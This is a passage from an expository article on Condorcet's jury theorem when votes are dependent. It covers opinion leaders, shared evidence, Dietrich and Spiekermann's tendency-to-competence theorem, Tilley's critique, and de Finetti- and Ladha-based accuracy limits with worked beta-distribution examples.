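Karge reaches the same threshold from the opposite direction, starting from the leader model and converting its copying rate into a correlation. The conversion relies on a theorem, proved by Karge and colleagues, that allows voters of unequal competence and any number of possible answers. It requires $r < \Delta/(\Delta+1)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the average voter, judging alone, favours the right answer over any wrong one. With two answers, $\Delta$ is $2p-1$ and the condition becomes $r < r^*$.

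### Leaders who know more than their followers

People usually follow someone because they think that person knows better. Let the leader be right with probability $c$, while followers left to themselves are still right with probability $p$. A follower's overall competence is now

$$\mu = rc + (1-r)p,$$

which is higher than $p$ if the leader is the better judge. The break does not move. It depends on how followers vote when the leader is wrong, and that probability is $p(1-r)$ whatever $c$ may be. Past the break the limit is $c$. Below it the limit is one, even for a leader who is always wrong.

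A good leader makes small groups more accurate and large ones less accurate. Suppose followers with $p = 0.7$ spend 40% of their votes copying a leader with $c = 0.9$. A majority of three followers is right with probability 0.861, against 0.784 for three voters who ignore the leader. With eleven voters the two groups are almost equally accurate (0.923 against 0.922), and from thirteen on, the group that ignores the leader is more accurate. The accuracy of the followers' majority never rises far above 0.9, and it tends to 0.9 as the group grows.

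The correlation also becomes harder to read. Karge shows that it is now

$$\rho = \frac{r^2c(1-c)}{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

and a leader who is rarely wrong has a small $c(1-c)$. For $p = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$ the correlation at the break is 0.040, about half its value for a leader of equal competence. A group just past the break, at $r = 0.3$, has a competence of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.044, far below the 0.117 that Ladha's condition allows at that competence. The group passes the test, and its majority really is better than its average member, but its accuracy limit is 0.9. Ladha's condition never promised more than an improvement on the average voter. It marks the boundary of a limit of one only when leader and followers are equally competent.

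Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, add that the copying rate is unlikely to stay fixed as the leader improves, since people pay more attention to leaders with a good record. They compare two leaders of voters with $p = 0.55$, for whom the break comes at $r = 0.09$. One leader is right 60% of the time and voters copy that leader on 5% of occasions. The other is right 80% of the time and voters copy that leader on 20%. The leader formula gives these accuracies:

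| Number of voters, $n$ | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0.633 | 0.844 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Leader right 60%, copied 5% | 0.638 | 0.827 | 0.969 | 1 |
| Leader right 80%, copied 20% | 0.735 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Cato and Inoue conclude that good leaders may harm democracy and bad leaders may help it. The arithmetic supports this for large electorates but contradicts it for committees. The conclusion also depends entirely on the assumption that voters copy better leaders more often. If voters copied both leaders at the same rate, the group would never do worse with the better leader, because followers are always more likely to be right when their leader is right. Cato and Inoue's copying rates are illustrative rather than measured.

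Their other model drops the assumed rates. Each voter has a private opinion, knows how reliable both that opinion and the leader are, and votes for the answer that is more probable given both. When the two disagree, the voter therefore follows the more reliable one. If the leader is even slightly more reliable than the voters, they all copy every time, and the group's accuracy equals the leader's, $c$, at any size. Copying is reasonable for each voter, since someone who is right 55% of the time should use a source that is right 80% of the time. But when everyone copies, the votes no longer reflect the private opinions, which in a large group would have been far more accurate, pooled, than the leader's.

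### Can voters defer and still be independent?

Guillermo Owen proved a theorem about opinion leaders before Boland and colleagues did, and subtitled it "Think for Yourself, John". In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) argues that this advice does not follow from the theorem, because two voters can each agree with the same leader more often than chance and still be right or wrong independently of each other. Deference then raises their competence without making their errors dependent.

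Estlund measures deference by fidelity, the proportion of occasions on which a voter and the leader give the same answer. This differs from the copying rate, because a voter who never copies will often agree with the leader anyway. In his main example the leader is right 80% of the time, two voters are right 60% of the time, and each has a fidelity of 60%. The outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Both voters right | Exactly one right | Neither right |
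|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both voters are right with probability $0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36$, which is $0.6^2$, so they are independent in the sense the theorem requires. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right 55% of the time. If the same independence held among 101 voters, deference would raise majority accuracy from 84% to 98%.

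Estlund requires that a voter's competence be at least as high as their fidelity to the leader (when both exceed one half). This rules out what he calls blind deference, because the voter has to, in his phrase, add some wisdom to the leader's. Suppose someone votes with a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten but has no sense of when the paper is wrong. If the paper is right 70% of the time, this reader is right with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, below the required 0.7. A reader who can recognise some of the paper's errors, and disagrees mostly in those cases, could reach 0.7.

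Estlund's condition, that a voter's competence is at least as high as their fidelity to the leader, holds exactly when the voter is right on at least half of the leader's mistakes. Competence and fidelity both include the occasions when voter and leader are right, but competence adds those when only the voter is right, and fidelity adds those when both are wrong. The condition is therefore the same as the break condition of the leader model, which bears on the accuracy limit but does not guarantee independence. Followers with $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.2$ meet it, with a fidelity of 0.664, yet their votes have a correlation of 0.04. Estlund would attribute this correlation to some influence besides the leader, but the model contains no other.

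Estlund's voters are right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. This difference alone positively correlates their successes, so the voters can be independent overall only if a negative correlation cancels it. In the example, the negative correlation appears when the leader is right. Both voters are then right 32.5% of the time, compared with 39% if they were independent. Estlund concedes that such an offset seems anomalous and that it is hard to imagine what would produce it in a real vote. He offers another set of probabilities meant to avoid it, in which the voters are independent when the leader is right and, he infers, when the leader is wrong. The inference is mistaken, because when the leader is wrong both voters are right 23.75% of the time, not the 25% that independence requires, so the negative correlation now occurs there instead.

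Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that such cancellation is rare. In large groups, Estlund's figures rule it out. If $n$ voters are each right 60% of the time and every pair is independent, the number of correct votes has variance $0.24n$. But the expected number of correct votes is $0.625n$ when the leader is right and $0.5n$ when the leader is wrong, and this difference by itself contributes a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.125n)^2 = 0.0025n^2$. That contribution cannot exceed the total variance, so a group with Estlund's competence, fidelity and leader can be independent in every pair only if it has at most 96 voters. Estlund suggests that 10,000 voters divided among 20 leaders could count as at least 9,980 independent ones, but each leader would then have about 500 followers, roughly five times as many as his own figures permit.

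His point about competence is stronger. Suppose voters who would be right 55% of the time alone learn to take a leader's advice selectively, so that they are right 65% of the time when the leader is right and still 55% when the leader is wrong. If the leader is right 80% of the time, the correlation between any two voters is about 0.007, so they are not independent. The majority of 101 such voters is still right 97% of the time, compared with 84% without the leader, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

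## Shared evidence and other common causes

Shared facts, theories or circumstances can correlate votes as strongly as an opinion leader does. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general rule, called the common cause principle, in 1956. If two things happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent given that cause.

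Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, illustrate the principle with flu, which causes both sore throats and fevers. Suppose that one patient in ten has flu, that each symptom occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients, and that the symptoms are independent within each group. A sore throat then raises the probability of a fever from 17% to 43%, because it is evidence of flu. Among patients with flu, the probability of a fever is 80% with or without a sore throat.

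### From the truth to the votes

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the graph behind Condorcet's theorem, an arrow runs from the truth (whether the defendant is guilty, say) straight to each vote. The votes have no other cause in common, so they are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List instead draw an arrow from the truth to the body of evidence, and one from the evidence to each vote. Guilt can then affect a juror's vote only through evidence that the whole jury sees. In this graph the votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone.

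A common cause of the votes can also be a cause of the fact being judged, rather than an effect of it. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine people in central London who judge whether the streets are wet in Windsor by checking whether the weather is bad in London. The weather over south-east England influences both their answers and the streets of Windsor. The condition of the streets causes none of the votes, but the votes are correlated with it, and they are all wrong on days when it rains in one place and not the other.

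A common cause can correlate voters' errors without carrying any information about the question they are voting on. When the economic advisers of 2007 all read the same bank balance sheets, they share evidence about whether a recession is coming. Weather that gives them all a headache on the day they report is not evidence about the economy, but it also correlates their errors, because each is more likely to blunder on a headache day. Shared theory is a subtler case. Dietrich and Spiekermann's advisers all assume that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure lenders against default) barely move together, so they all misread sound figures in the same way.

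Private causes are influences on only one voter, such as one adviser's quarrel at home. They make individual votes unpredictable without correlating them, and a majority vote tends to cancel the errors they produce.

### A jury with one body of evidence

Dietrich and List contrast two juries. In the first, each juror has seen the crime scene from a different angle and brings a separate piece of evidence. Each extra juror adds information, so Condorcet's theorem can apply, but only if the supply of independent evidence never runs out. In the second, all jurors rely on what they saw and heard in court, so adding jurors adds no evidence. Real trials are nearly always of the second type, since rules of evidence require jurors to ignore anything else.

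To model shared evidence, Dietrich and List introduce an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets any body of evidence as well as possible. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and nothing else clears them. A juror's skill is the probability of agreeing with the ideal observer, which Dietrich and List assume is above one half for any evidence.

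In the simplest version, this skill has the same value $h$ for all evidence. Let $g$ be the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If it is not, the majority is right when most jurors agree with the ideal observer. If it is misleading, the majority is right only when most jurors disagree with the ideal observer. With $C_n(x)$ again standing for the majority accuracy of $n$ independent voters who are each right with probability $x$,

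$$P_n = g\,C_n(h) + (1-g)\,[1 - C_n(h)].$$

As $n$ grows, $C_n(h)$ tends to one and majority accuracy tends to $g$. If $h = 0.7$ and $g = 0.9$, one juror is right 66% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 84% of the time, and no jury exceeds 90%. Adding jurors offsets individual mistakes in reading the evidence but cannot correct for misleading evidence. If every juror read the evidence as well as the ideal observer, one juror would already reach 90% and adding more would not help.

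Unanimity is also weaker proof than it seems. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and twelve jurors all vote to convict. If they were independent given the truth and each right 70% of the time, the odds of guilt would be about 26,000 to one. With shared evidence, $h = 0.7$ and $g = 0.9$, the odds are 9 to one. Twelve matching votes leave almost no doubt about which way the evidence points, but the evidence is misleading one time in ten. Dietrich and List prove that even a unanimous jury of unlimited size may not establish guilt "beyond reasonable doubt", depending on how much certainty that standard requires. In this example, the votes alone can never make guilt more than 90% likely, so they could not satisfy a court that required 95% certainty.

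A large group can outvote a mistaken opinion leader if its members copy the leader rarely enough. But Dietrich and List's jurors cannot outvote misleading evidence, because they have no access to the truth except through the evidence they share. Any chance that this evidence is misleading lowers the limit of the majority's accuracy by that amount.

Their assumption about jurors' skill is optimistic, though. Jurors who share a faulty theory may misread sound evidence more often than not, and a large jury would then be wrong even when the ideal observer was right. A model that covers such cases has to include every common cause of the jurors' votes, not only the evidence.

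### Independence or competence, but not both

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that Condorcet's premises of competence and independence cannot be justified together once the model includes all the common causes of the votes. Judges decide most criminal cases correctly, so each judge's probability of being right exceeds one half for a case drawn at random. The judges' votes can reasonably be treated as independent given a particular case, with its witnesses and its deliberation, because nothing remains that could correlate them. But a judge who is usually right may still be likely to be wrong in that particular case.

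An innocent defendant might confess in court to protect the real murderer. The judges may well vote independently given everything that happened in the courtroom, but nearly all of them will convict. An outside observer who sees how heavily the judges lean towards conviction can infer that their competence on this case is close to either one or zero, but can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant did it. Dietrich concludes that checking competence on a given case may be harder than finding the right verdict.

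When a case is drawn at random, competence is plausible again, because misleading cases are the exception. But the judges' errors are no longer independent, because one judge's mistake is a sign that the case may be misleading.

Dietrich thinks this explains a long dispute about whether discussion before a vote destroys independence. It does when the case is random but not when the case is fixed, and each side has had only one of these situations in mind.

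Competence and independence are in tension, but they can hold together. If no problems were misleading, voters could be competent and independent on every problem, and the probability of a correct majority would approach one as the group grew, as in Condorcet's theorem. But misleading problems are hard to avoid, and they can arise even when the evidence is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel voting on whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the data will also fit many nearby figures, so most of the panel may sensibly vote no. The voters' competence, averaged over all such questions, is high because such specific claims are rarely true, but it is below one half whenever the claim is true.

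### What counts as the problem

Dietrich defines a problem as the correct answer together with the circumstances in which people look for it, meaning all the common causes of their votes. Problem-specific competence, $p_\pi$, is the probability that a voter answers problem $\pi$ correctly. The definition of a problem has to leave out private causes. If it included how each juror had slept and whether she was listening to the witness, her vote would be almost or entirely determined.

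The description of the problem has to include the correct answer as well as the common causes, because those causes do not always determine the answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2011 talk *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* gives the example of jurors who learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influences all of them, but it does not settle whether she is guilty. Suppose 70% of such defendants are guilty, and each juror, on hearing of the purchase, independently votes "guilty" with probability 0.8. A juror is then right with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. Two jurors are both right with probability $0.7 \times 0.64 + 0.3 \times 0.04 = 0.46$, well above $0.62^2 = 0.38$. Given the purchase, their votes are independent but their successes are not, and majority accuracy depends on their successes. Including the defendant's guilt or innocence in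 the description removes this correlation.

Even with both ingredients, independence given the problem fails if voters copy each other's votes, or if the votes bring about the truth, as when predictions of a bank run cause one. It can also fail when the truth depends on several things and different voters look at different ones. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, two parties will form a coalition only if both want to, and each of two experts studies just one party. Suppose no coalition will form. Then one expert's mistake makes the other more likely to be right. If the expert on party A predicts a coalition, A is probably willing, so B is probably not, and the expert on B will probably get it right.

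### When average competence misleads

Dietrich and Spiekermann show with one example why competence averaged over problems is not enough. Half the problems their economists face are easy, and each economist answers them correctly with probability 0.99. The other half are misleading, if only just, since each economist answers them correctly with probability 0.49. Average competence is

$$p = \tfrac12 \times 0.99 + \tfrac12 \times 0.49 = 0.74.$$

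Given the problem, the economists are independent, so majority accuracy is $\tfrac12 C_n(0.99) + \tfrac12 C_n(0.49)$:

| Number of voters, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.990 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 1 |
| Misleading problems | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.263 | 0.023 | 0 |
| All problems | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.710 | 0.632 | 0.511 | 0.5 |

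A panel of three economists is right slightly more often than a single economist, but adding more members lowers its accuracy. Larger panels gain almost nothing on easy problems, while on misleading problems a slight individual tendency to err becomes a near-certain collective mistake as the panel grows. A very large panel whose members are each right 74% of the time is right half the time.

The decline is slow because 0.49 is close to one half. It would be very small in a committee of ordinary size but nearly complete in an electorate.

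### The theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by keeping independence given the problem and asking for less competence. Their theorem has two premises.

- Independence given the problem: for any given problem, the events that the various voters are correct are independent.
- Tendency to competence: on any given problem all voters have the same competence $p_\pi$, and for every $\varepsilon$ from just above zero up to one half, $p_\pi$ is at least as likely to equal $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ as to equal $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. (If competence varies continuously, the same comparison applies to its probability density.)

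So voters may be wrong more often than not on some problems, as long as a competence of 0.4 is no more common than one of 0.6, a competence of 0.2 no more common than one of 0.8, and so on. The economists don't meet this condition, because their competence is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51.

From these premises Dietrich and Spiekermann derive two conclusions. Majority accuracy never falls as the group grows, and it approaches the limit

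$$P_\infty = \Pr\left(p_\pi > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(p_\pi = \tfrac12\right),$$

which is less than one unless competence exceeds one half on every problem that has any chance of arising. They summarise the result as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". A theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1993 for interchangeable voters is closely related.

The limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to one problem at a time. Given a problem, the votes are independent and each is correct with probability $p_\pi$, so the share of correct votes approaches $p_\pi$ as the group grows. The majority of a very large group is therefore almost certain to be right if $p_\pi$ is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. If $p_\pi$ is exactly one half, the majority is equally likely to be right or wrong at every odd group size. Averaging 1, 0 and one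 half over the problems the group may face gives the formula. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% misleading, a very large panel of economists is right 80% of the time. Whether each economist is right on the easy problems 55% or 95% of the time affects how fast the panel's accuracy approaches the limit, but not the limit itself.

### Why more voters help

That majority accuracy keeps rising is harder to prove, because on misleading problems every added pair of voters lowers it. The proof works by matching each misleading problem against an easy one. If voters are right with probability $1-x$, a majority of them is right exactly as often as a majority of voters with competence $x$ is wrong, so

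$$C_n(1-x) = 1 - C_n(x).$$

Take all the problems on which competence is either $x$ or $1-x$, with $x$ above one half. Their contribution to majority accuracy is

$$\Pr(x)\,C_n(x) + \Pr(1-x)\,[1 - C_n(x)] = \Pr(1-x) + [\Pr(x) - \Pr(1-x)]\,C_n(x),$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of a problem with competence $x$. Suppose the two kinds of problem are equally common. The bracket is then zero and group size makes no difference, since what the group gains on one kind it loses on the other. If the easy kind is more common, the surplus of easy problems behaves as in Condorcet's original theorem, and $C_n(x)$ rises with $n$. Adding up over all values of $x$ above one half, together with the problems on which competence is exactly one half, gives

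$$P_n = \Pr\left(p_\pi < \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\Pr\left(p_\pi = \tfrac12\right) + \sum_{x > 1/2} [\Pr(x) - \Pr(1-x)]\,C_n(x).$$

Tendency to competence means that no bracket is negative. Every term then rises with $n$ or stays the same, so the total does too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann draw one distribution that meets the requirement. Competence takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Competence 1 is therefore more probable than 0 by 0.05, 0.8 more probable than 0.2 by 0.10, and 0.6 more probable than 0.4 by 0.15. Misleading problems, those with competence below one half, have a total probability of 0.35. A single voter is right 57% of the time, a majority of three 58.7%, a majority of eleven 61.2% and a majority of 101 voters 64.7%. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 65%. The gains are small because more than half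 the problems fall into equally probable pairs, such as 0.8 and 0.2, where a larger group gains as much accuracy on one as it loses on the other. Among the remaining problems, a single voter is already always right on those with competence 1.

The premise concerns how often voters are right, not how well they can tell the two answers apart. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a case that their theorem covers and Condorcet's does not, in which voters are right with probability 0.6 when one answer is correct and 0.4 when the other is, and the first answer is correct more often. If the answers are "guilty" and "innocent", these jurors vote "guilty" with probability 0.6 whatever the facts. Suppose 70% of defendants are guilty. One such juror is right 54% of the time, and a very large jury is right 70% of the time because it convicts everyone. Majority accuracy rises in line with the theorem, even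 though the verdict doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty.

### Deliberation

Under Condorcet's premises, the value of discussion before a vote is uncertain. Discussion may make people better informed, but it also exposes them to the same arguments, which correlates their votes, and the theorem gives no way to weigh the two effects. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that voters lose their independence only when one votes a certain way because another does, not when a good argument persuades them. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that a persuasive speech is still a common cause of the votes of everyone who heard it, so the votes are independent given the problem but not given the truth alone.

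Dietrich and Spiekermann count deliberation as part of the problem, along with the evidence and the weather. Votes then remain independent given the problem, whatever the voters say to each other, and deliberation matters only through its effect on problem-specific competence. If deliberation or education raises that competence, it raises the majority's accuracy. In Condorcet's framework, neither matters much in a large electorate, which is almost certain to be right as long as its members are slightly better than chance. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's framework, both can raise the accuracy limit by turning misleading problems into easy ones.

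Not every gain in competence has this effect. In the earlier example, all the jurors hear the same witnesses, and each juror is right with probability 0.825 in the four trials out of five where the testimony is sound and 0.45 in the rest. If discussion helps jurors spot unreliable witnesses, so that 0.45 becomes 0.55, average competence rises only from 0.75 to 0.77, but majority accuracy with eleven jurors rises from 87% to 92%, and its limit as the jury grows rises from 80% to 100%. If discussion instead makes everyone more confident in whatever the testimony suggests, so that 0.825 becomes 0.95 and 0.45 becomes 0.35, average competence rises much more, to 0.83, but majority accuracy with eleven jurors falls from 87% to 83%, and the limit stays at 80%. Jurors who judged this discussion by their individual records would wrongly conclude that it had improved their verdicts.

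The effect of deliberation depends on what people bring to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation usually improves judgement, because each person can then draw on sources that only some had before. A group that already shares its sources has little to gain. Deliberation can also spread misleading evidence, give bad leaders an audience or set off a cascade of copied opinions, according to the same entry.

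The theorem compares groups of different sizes that face the same distribution of problem-specific competence. But if deliberation is part of the problem, a panel of five and an assembly of five hundred face different problems even when the question and the evidence are identical, because they cannot hold the same discussion. Dietrich acknowledges in his 2008 paper that treating a person's vote as unaffected by group size is an idealisation. The theorem's conclusion that larger groups do at least as well therefore applies directly only when discussion does not get worse as the group grows.

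### How much the competence premise demands

In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *N Angry Men*, Tilley (2014) accepts the analysis of common causes but argues that the theorem rests on an implausible premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann paraphrase tendency to competence as the condition that voters are more likely to face a problem on which they are competent than one on which they are not. Tilley points out that the formal condition is much stricter. Suppose voters are always right on 99% of problems and right with probability 0.49 on the other 1%. They easily satisfy the paraphrase but fail the formal condition, because their competence is never 0.51. Tilley calls this "damning". He adds that the voters would pass if they were worse, with a competence of 0 instead of 0.49 on the rare problems.

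He is right about the paraphrase, but his example does not discredit the theorem. In it, a single voter is right 99.49% of the time and a very large group is right 99% of the time. Larger groups do worse here, so any premise that admitted this case would make the theorem false. The voters with a competence of 0 on the rare problems satisfy the condition because groups of them are right exactly 99% of the time at every size, so their accuracy never falls. "Tendency to competence" is a poor name for the condition, which captures whether extra voters help rather than how good the voters are.

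Tilley's stronger point is that no simpler condition can replace this one. He tests the paraphrase, which requires only that easy problems be at least as common as misleading ones. If competence is 0.6 on 60% of problems and 0.25 on the rest, that requirement is met, but majority accuracy falls from 46.0% with one voter to 45.1% with five before climbing towards 60%. He also tests requiring average competence above one half, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of the economists already shows to be insufficient, and proves that such failures can occur at any group size and with any number of competence levels from two up.

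His calculations also show why the condition has to be so detailed. In Condorcet's setting, adding two voters to a group of $n = 2m+1$ changes accuracy by an amount proportional to $(2p-1)[p(1-p)]^{m+1}$. With many problems, the change is the average of this expression over $p_\pi$. In a large group, values near one half outweigh the others, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there and is raised to a high power. Whether a large group gains from more voters therefore depends on the problems where competence is closest to one half, even if they are rare. In Tilley's example, 0.6 is closer to one half than 0.25, so accuracy eventually rises. For the economists, 0.49 is closer than 0.99, so accuracy eventually falls.

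Dietrich and Spiekermann anticipate part of this objection. They remark that a distribution with only the values 0.49 and 0.99 is artificial, and that realistic distributions cover the range evenly on both sides of one half. Such a distribution can meet the condition but doesn't have to. Suppose competence is 0.9 on 60% of problems, 0.6 on 10%, 0.4 on 25% and 0.1 on 5%, values that are symmetric about one half. Most problems are very easy and most of the misleading ones are only mildly so, which could plausibly describe a competent profession. Majority accuracy is 70.5% with one voter, peaks at 74.3% with five, and then falls toward 70%, reaching 70.3% with 101. Ruling out such a pattern requires knowing how often voters face problems on which they do slightly better than chance and how often they face ones on which they do slightly worse, and these are the hardest problems to tell apart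 from a record of votes.

The objection does not affect the accuracy limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann's proof uses tendency to competence only to show that accuracy never falls. The limit formula requires only that votes be independent given the problem and that voters be equally competent on each problem. It gives the right answer for the economists, for both of Tilley's examples and for the profession whose accuracy peaks at five.

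## How to calculate the accuracy limit

A group's accuracy limit depends on how often it faces misleading problems. Hardly anyone has enough information to work this out by tracing every common cause of the votes. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that makes the tracing unnecessary, and Krishna Ladha applied it to juries in 1993.

### A competence drawn once per problem

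De Finetti's theorem concerns interchangeable voters. If voters are interchangeable, the probability that only the first and third are right, for example, equals the probability that only the second and fifth are. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that interchangeability can describe the beliefs of an observer who knows too little to tell the voters apart, even if the voters actually differ.

If any group of such voters could be enlarged indefinitely without breaking the symmetry, then by de Finetti's theorem there is a random quantity $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, such that, given $\alpha$, the votes are independent and each is correct with probability $\alpha$. The voters behave as if one competence were drawn at random for each problem and each voter then separately tossed a coin with that bias.

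This lets $\alpha$ replace problem-specific competence without requiring a list of the causes behind it. It is the share of correct votes that a group approaches as it grows. The limit formula still holds with $\alpha$ in place of $p_\pi$, so the accuracy limit is the probability that $\alpha$ exceeds one half, plus half the probability that it equals one half.

This works only if the supply of voters is endless. Suppose that on every problem exactly two of three voters, chosen at random, are right. The voters are interchangeable, but no distribution of $\alpha$ describes them, because independent voters with any competence above zero would sometimes all be right, and these three never are. A fourth voter could not join them on the same terms, because every three of the four would then have to include exactly two who are right, which is impossible.

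### Correlation as the spread of competence

Given $\alpha$, two voters are both right with probability $\alpha^2$. Averaged over problems, a single voter is right with probability $E(\alpha) = p$ and a pair with probability $E(\alpha^2)$. Putting these into the definition of pairwise correlation gives

$$\rho = \frac{E(\alpha^2) - p^2}{pq} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{pq}.$$

The correlation between two voters measures how much competence varies from problem to problem. It equals the variance of $\alpha$ divided by $pq$. The jury that recognises guilt more easily than innocence and the jury with the shared testimony both have a variance of 0.0225 and a $pq$ of 0.1875, so both have a correlation of 0.12.

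Voters from an endless supply cannot be negatively correlated, because a variance cannot be negative. The theorem also explains why Bahadur's distribution, with its higher correlations set to zero, fits only small groups. The correlation among four voters is the average product of their votes, after subtracting each vote's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here it equals $E[(\alpha-p)^4]/(pq)^2$, which is zero only if $\alpha$ always equals $p$. The voters are then independent, so in an endless supply any positive pairwise correlation comes with a positive four-way one.

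Knowing that voters come from an endless supply also narrows the possible accuracy of small groups. For three voters with $p = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0.2$, Kaniovski found that majority accuracy could lie anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. If the three come from an endless supply, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confines the probability that all of them are right, $E(\alpha^3)$, to between 0.48 and 0.51, so majority accuracy lies between 0.78 and 0.84. It is 0.84 when the voters have $\alpha = 0.8$ on 15 problems in 16 and are always wrong on the other. It is 0.78 when they are always right on three problems in eight and have $\alpha = 0.6$ on the rest. As the groups grow, accuracy approaches 0.94 in the first case and 1 in the second, so their order reverses.

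### Ladha's theorem of 1993

Ladha assumed interchangeable voters and concluded that a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, provided that the distribution of $\alpha$ belongs to one of three families:

- distributions with a single peak, symmetric about a mean above one half;
- distributions confined to values above one half;
- beta distributions with a mean above one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann noticed that every member of these families meets their own condition, tendency to competence, which requires $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ to be at least as probable as $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. A symmetric single-peaked distribution whose mean exceeds one half meets it because $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ is nearer the peak. A distribution confined to values above one half meets it because $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ has zero probability. For a beta distribution with parameters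 $a$ and $b$, the density at $x$ is $\left(x/(1-x)\right)^{a-b}$ times the density at $1-x$, and this factor is greater than one when $x$ exceeds one half and $a$ exceeds $b$.

The only condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann's generalisation places on the shape of the distribution is tendency to competence. It covers lopsided cases that Ladha's families leave out, such as the six-valued distribution with a limit of 65%. They also prove more than Ladha, who compared a majority with a single voter. They show that accuracy never falls as the group grows, and they give the limit.

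They also correct a small error in Ladha's theorem. Ladha claimed that the majority is strictly better than one voter, but his conditions allow $\alpha$ to be 1 on every problem, in which case voters never err and the majority can only match them. The theorem holds if "better" is replaced with "at least as good" or if that case is excluded.

Ladha's conditions do little to determine the limit. If $\alpha$ is always above one half, the limit is one. If $\alpha$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, which is a symmetric distribution with mean 0.7, the limit is five sixths. Kaniovski reports that Ladha extended his results to several more distributions in 1995. Dietrich and Spiekermann criticize many theorems about dependent voters for keeping the implausible conclusion that large groups are infallible, but name one of Ladha's 1995 propositions as a notable exception.

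### The beta distribution worked through

The beta distribution is the most convenient of Ladha's families, because it can take many shapes on the interval from 0 to 1 and the sums come out exactly. Its density is proportional to $\alpha^{a-1}(1-\alpha)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $pq/(a+b+1)$, so

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

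Anyone who has estimates of $p$ and $\rho$ can solve for the parameters, which are $a = p(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $b = q(1-\rho)/\rho$.

Take $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The density is then $2\alpha$, which rises in a straight line from zero, so voters are more often good at a problem than bad at it. Competence is $2/3$ and the correlation is $1/4$. The probability that exactly $k$ of $n$ voters are right is the binomial probability averaged over $\alpha$:

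$$\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 \alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k}\,2\alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{2(k+1)}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

Each additional correct vote makes an outcome slightly more likely, and a unanimous correct vote is the likeliest of all. Adding up the outcomes from $k = (n+1)/2$ to $n$ gives

$$P_n = \frac{3n+5}{4(n+2)} = 1 - \frac{n+3}{4(n+2)}.$$

| Number of voters, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 101 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
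| Beta with $a=2$, $b=1$ | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.748 | 0.75 |
| Independent, $p = 2/3$ | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.855 | >0.999 | 1 |

The area under the density $2\alpha$ from 0 to one half is one quarter, so the majority of a large group is wrong on a quarter of problems, which confirms the limit of 3/4. With $n$ voters, accuracy is $1/(4(n+2))$ below the limit, so nine voters come within 0.023 of it.

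When the beta distribution's parameters $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, the limit can be calculated without integration. The probability that the majority of a very large group is wrong equals the probability of at least $a$ heads in $a+b-1$ tosses of a fair coin. This is because the $a$-th smallest of $a+b-1$ numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and it is below one half when at least $a$ of the numbers are. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the majority is wrong with the probability of two heads in two tosses, which is one quarter. With $a = 7$ and $b = 3$, so that $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.09$, the probability of at least seven heads in nine tosses is 0.09, so the limit is 0.91.

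### When each vote shifts the next

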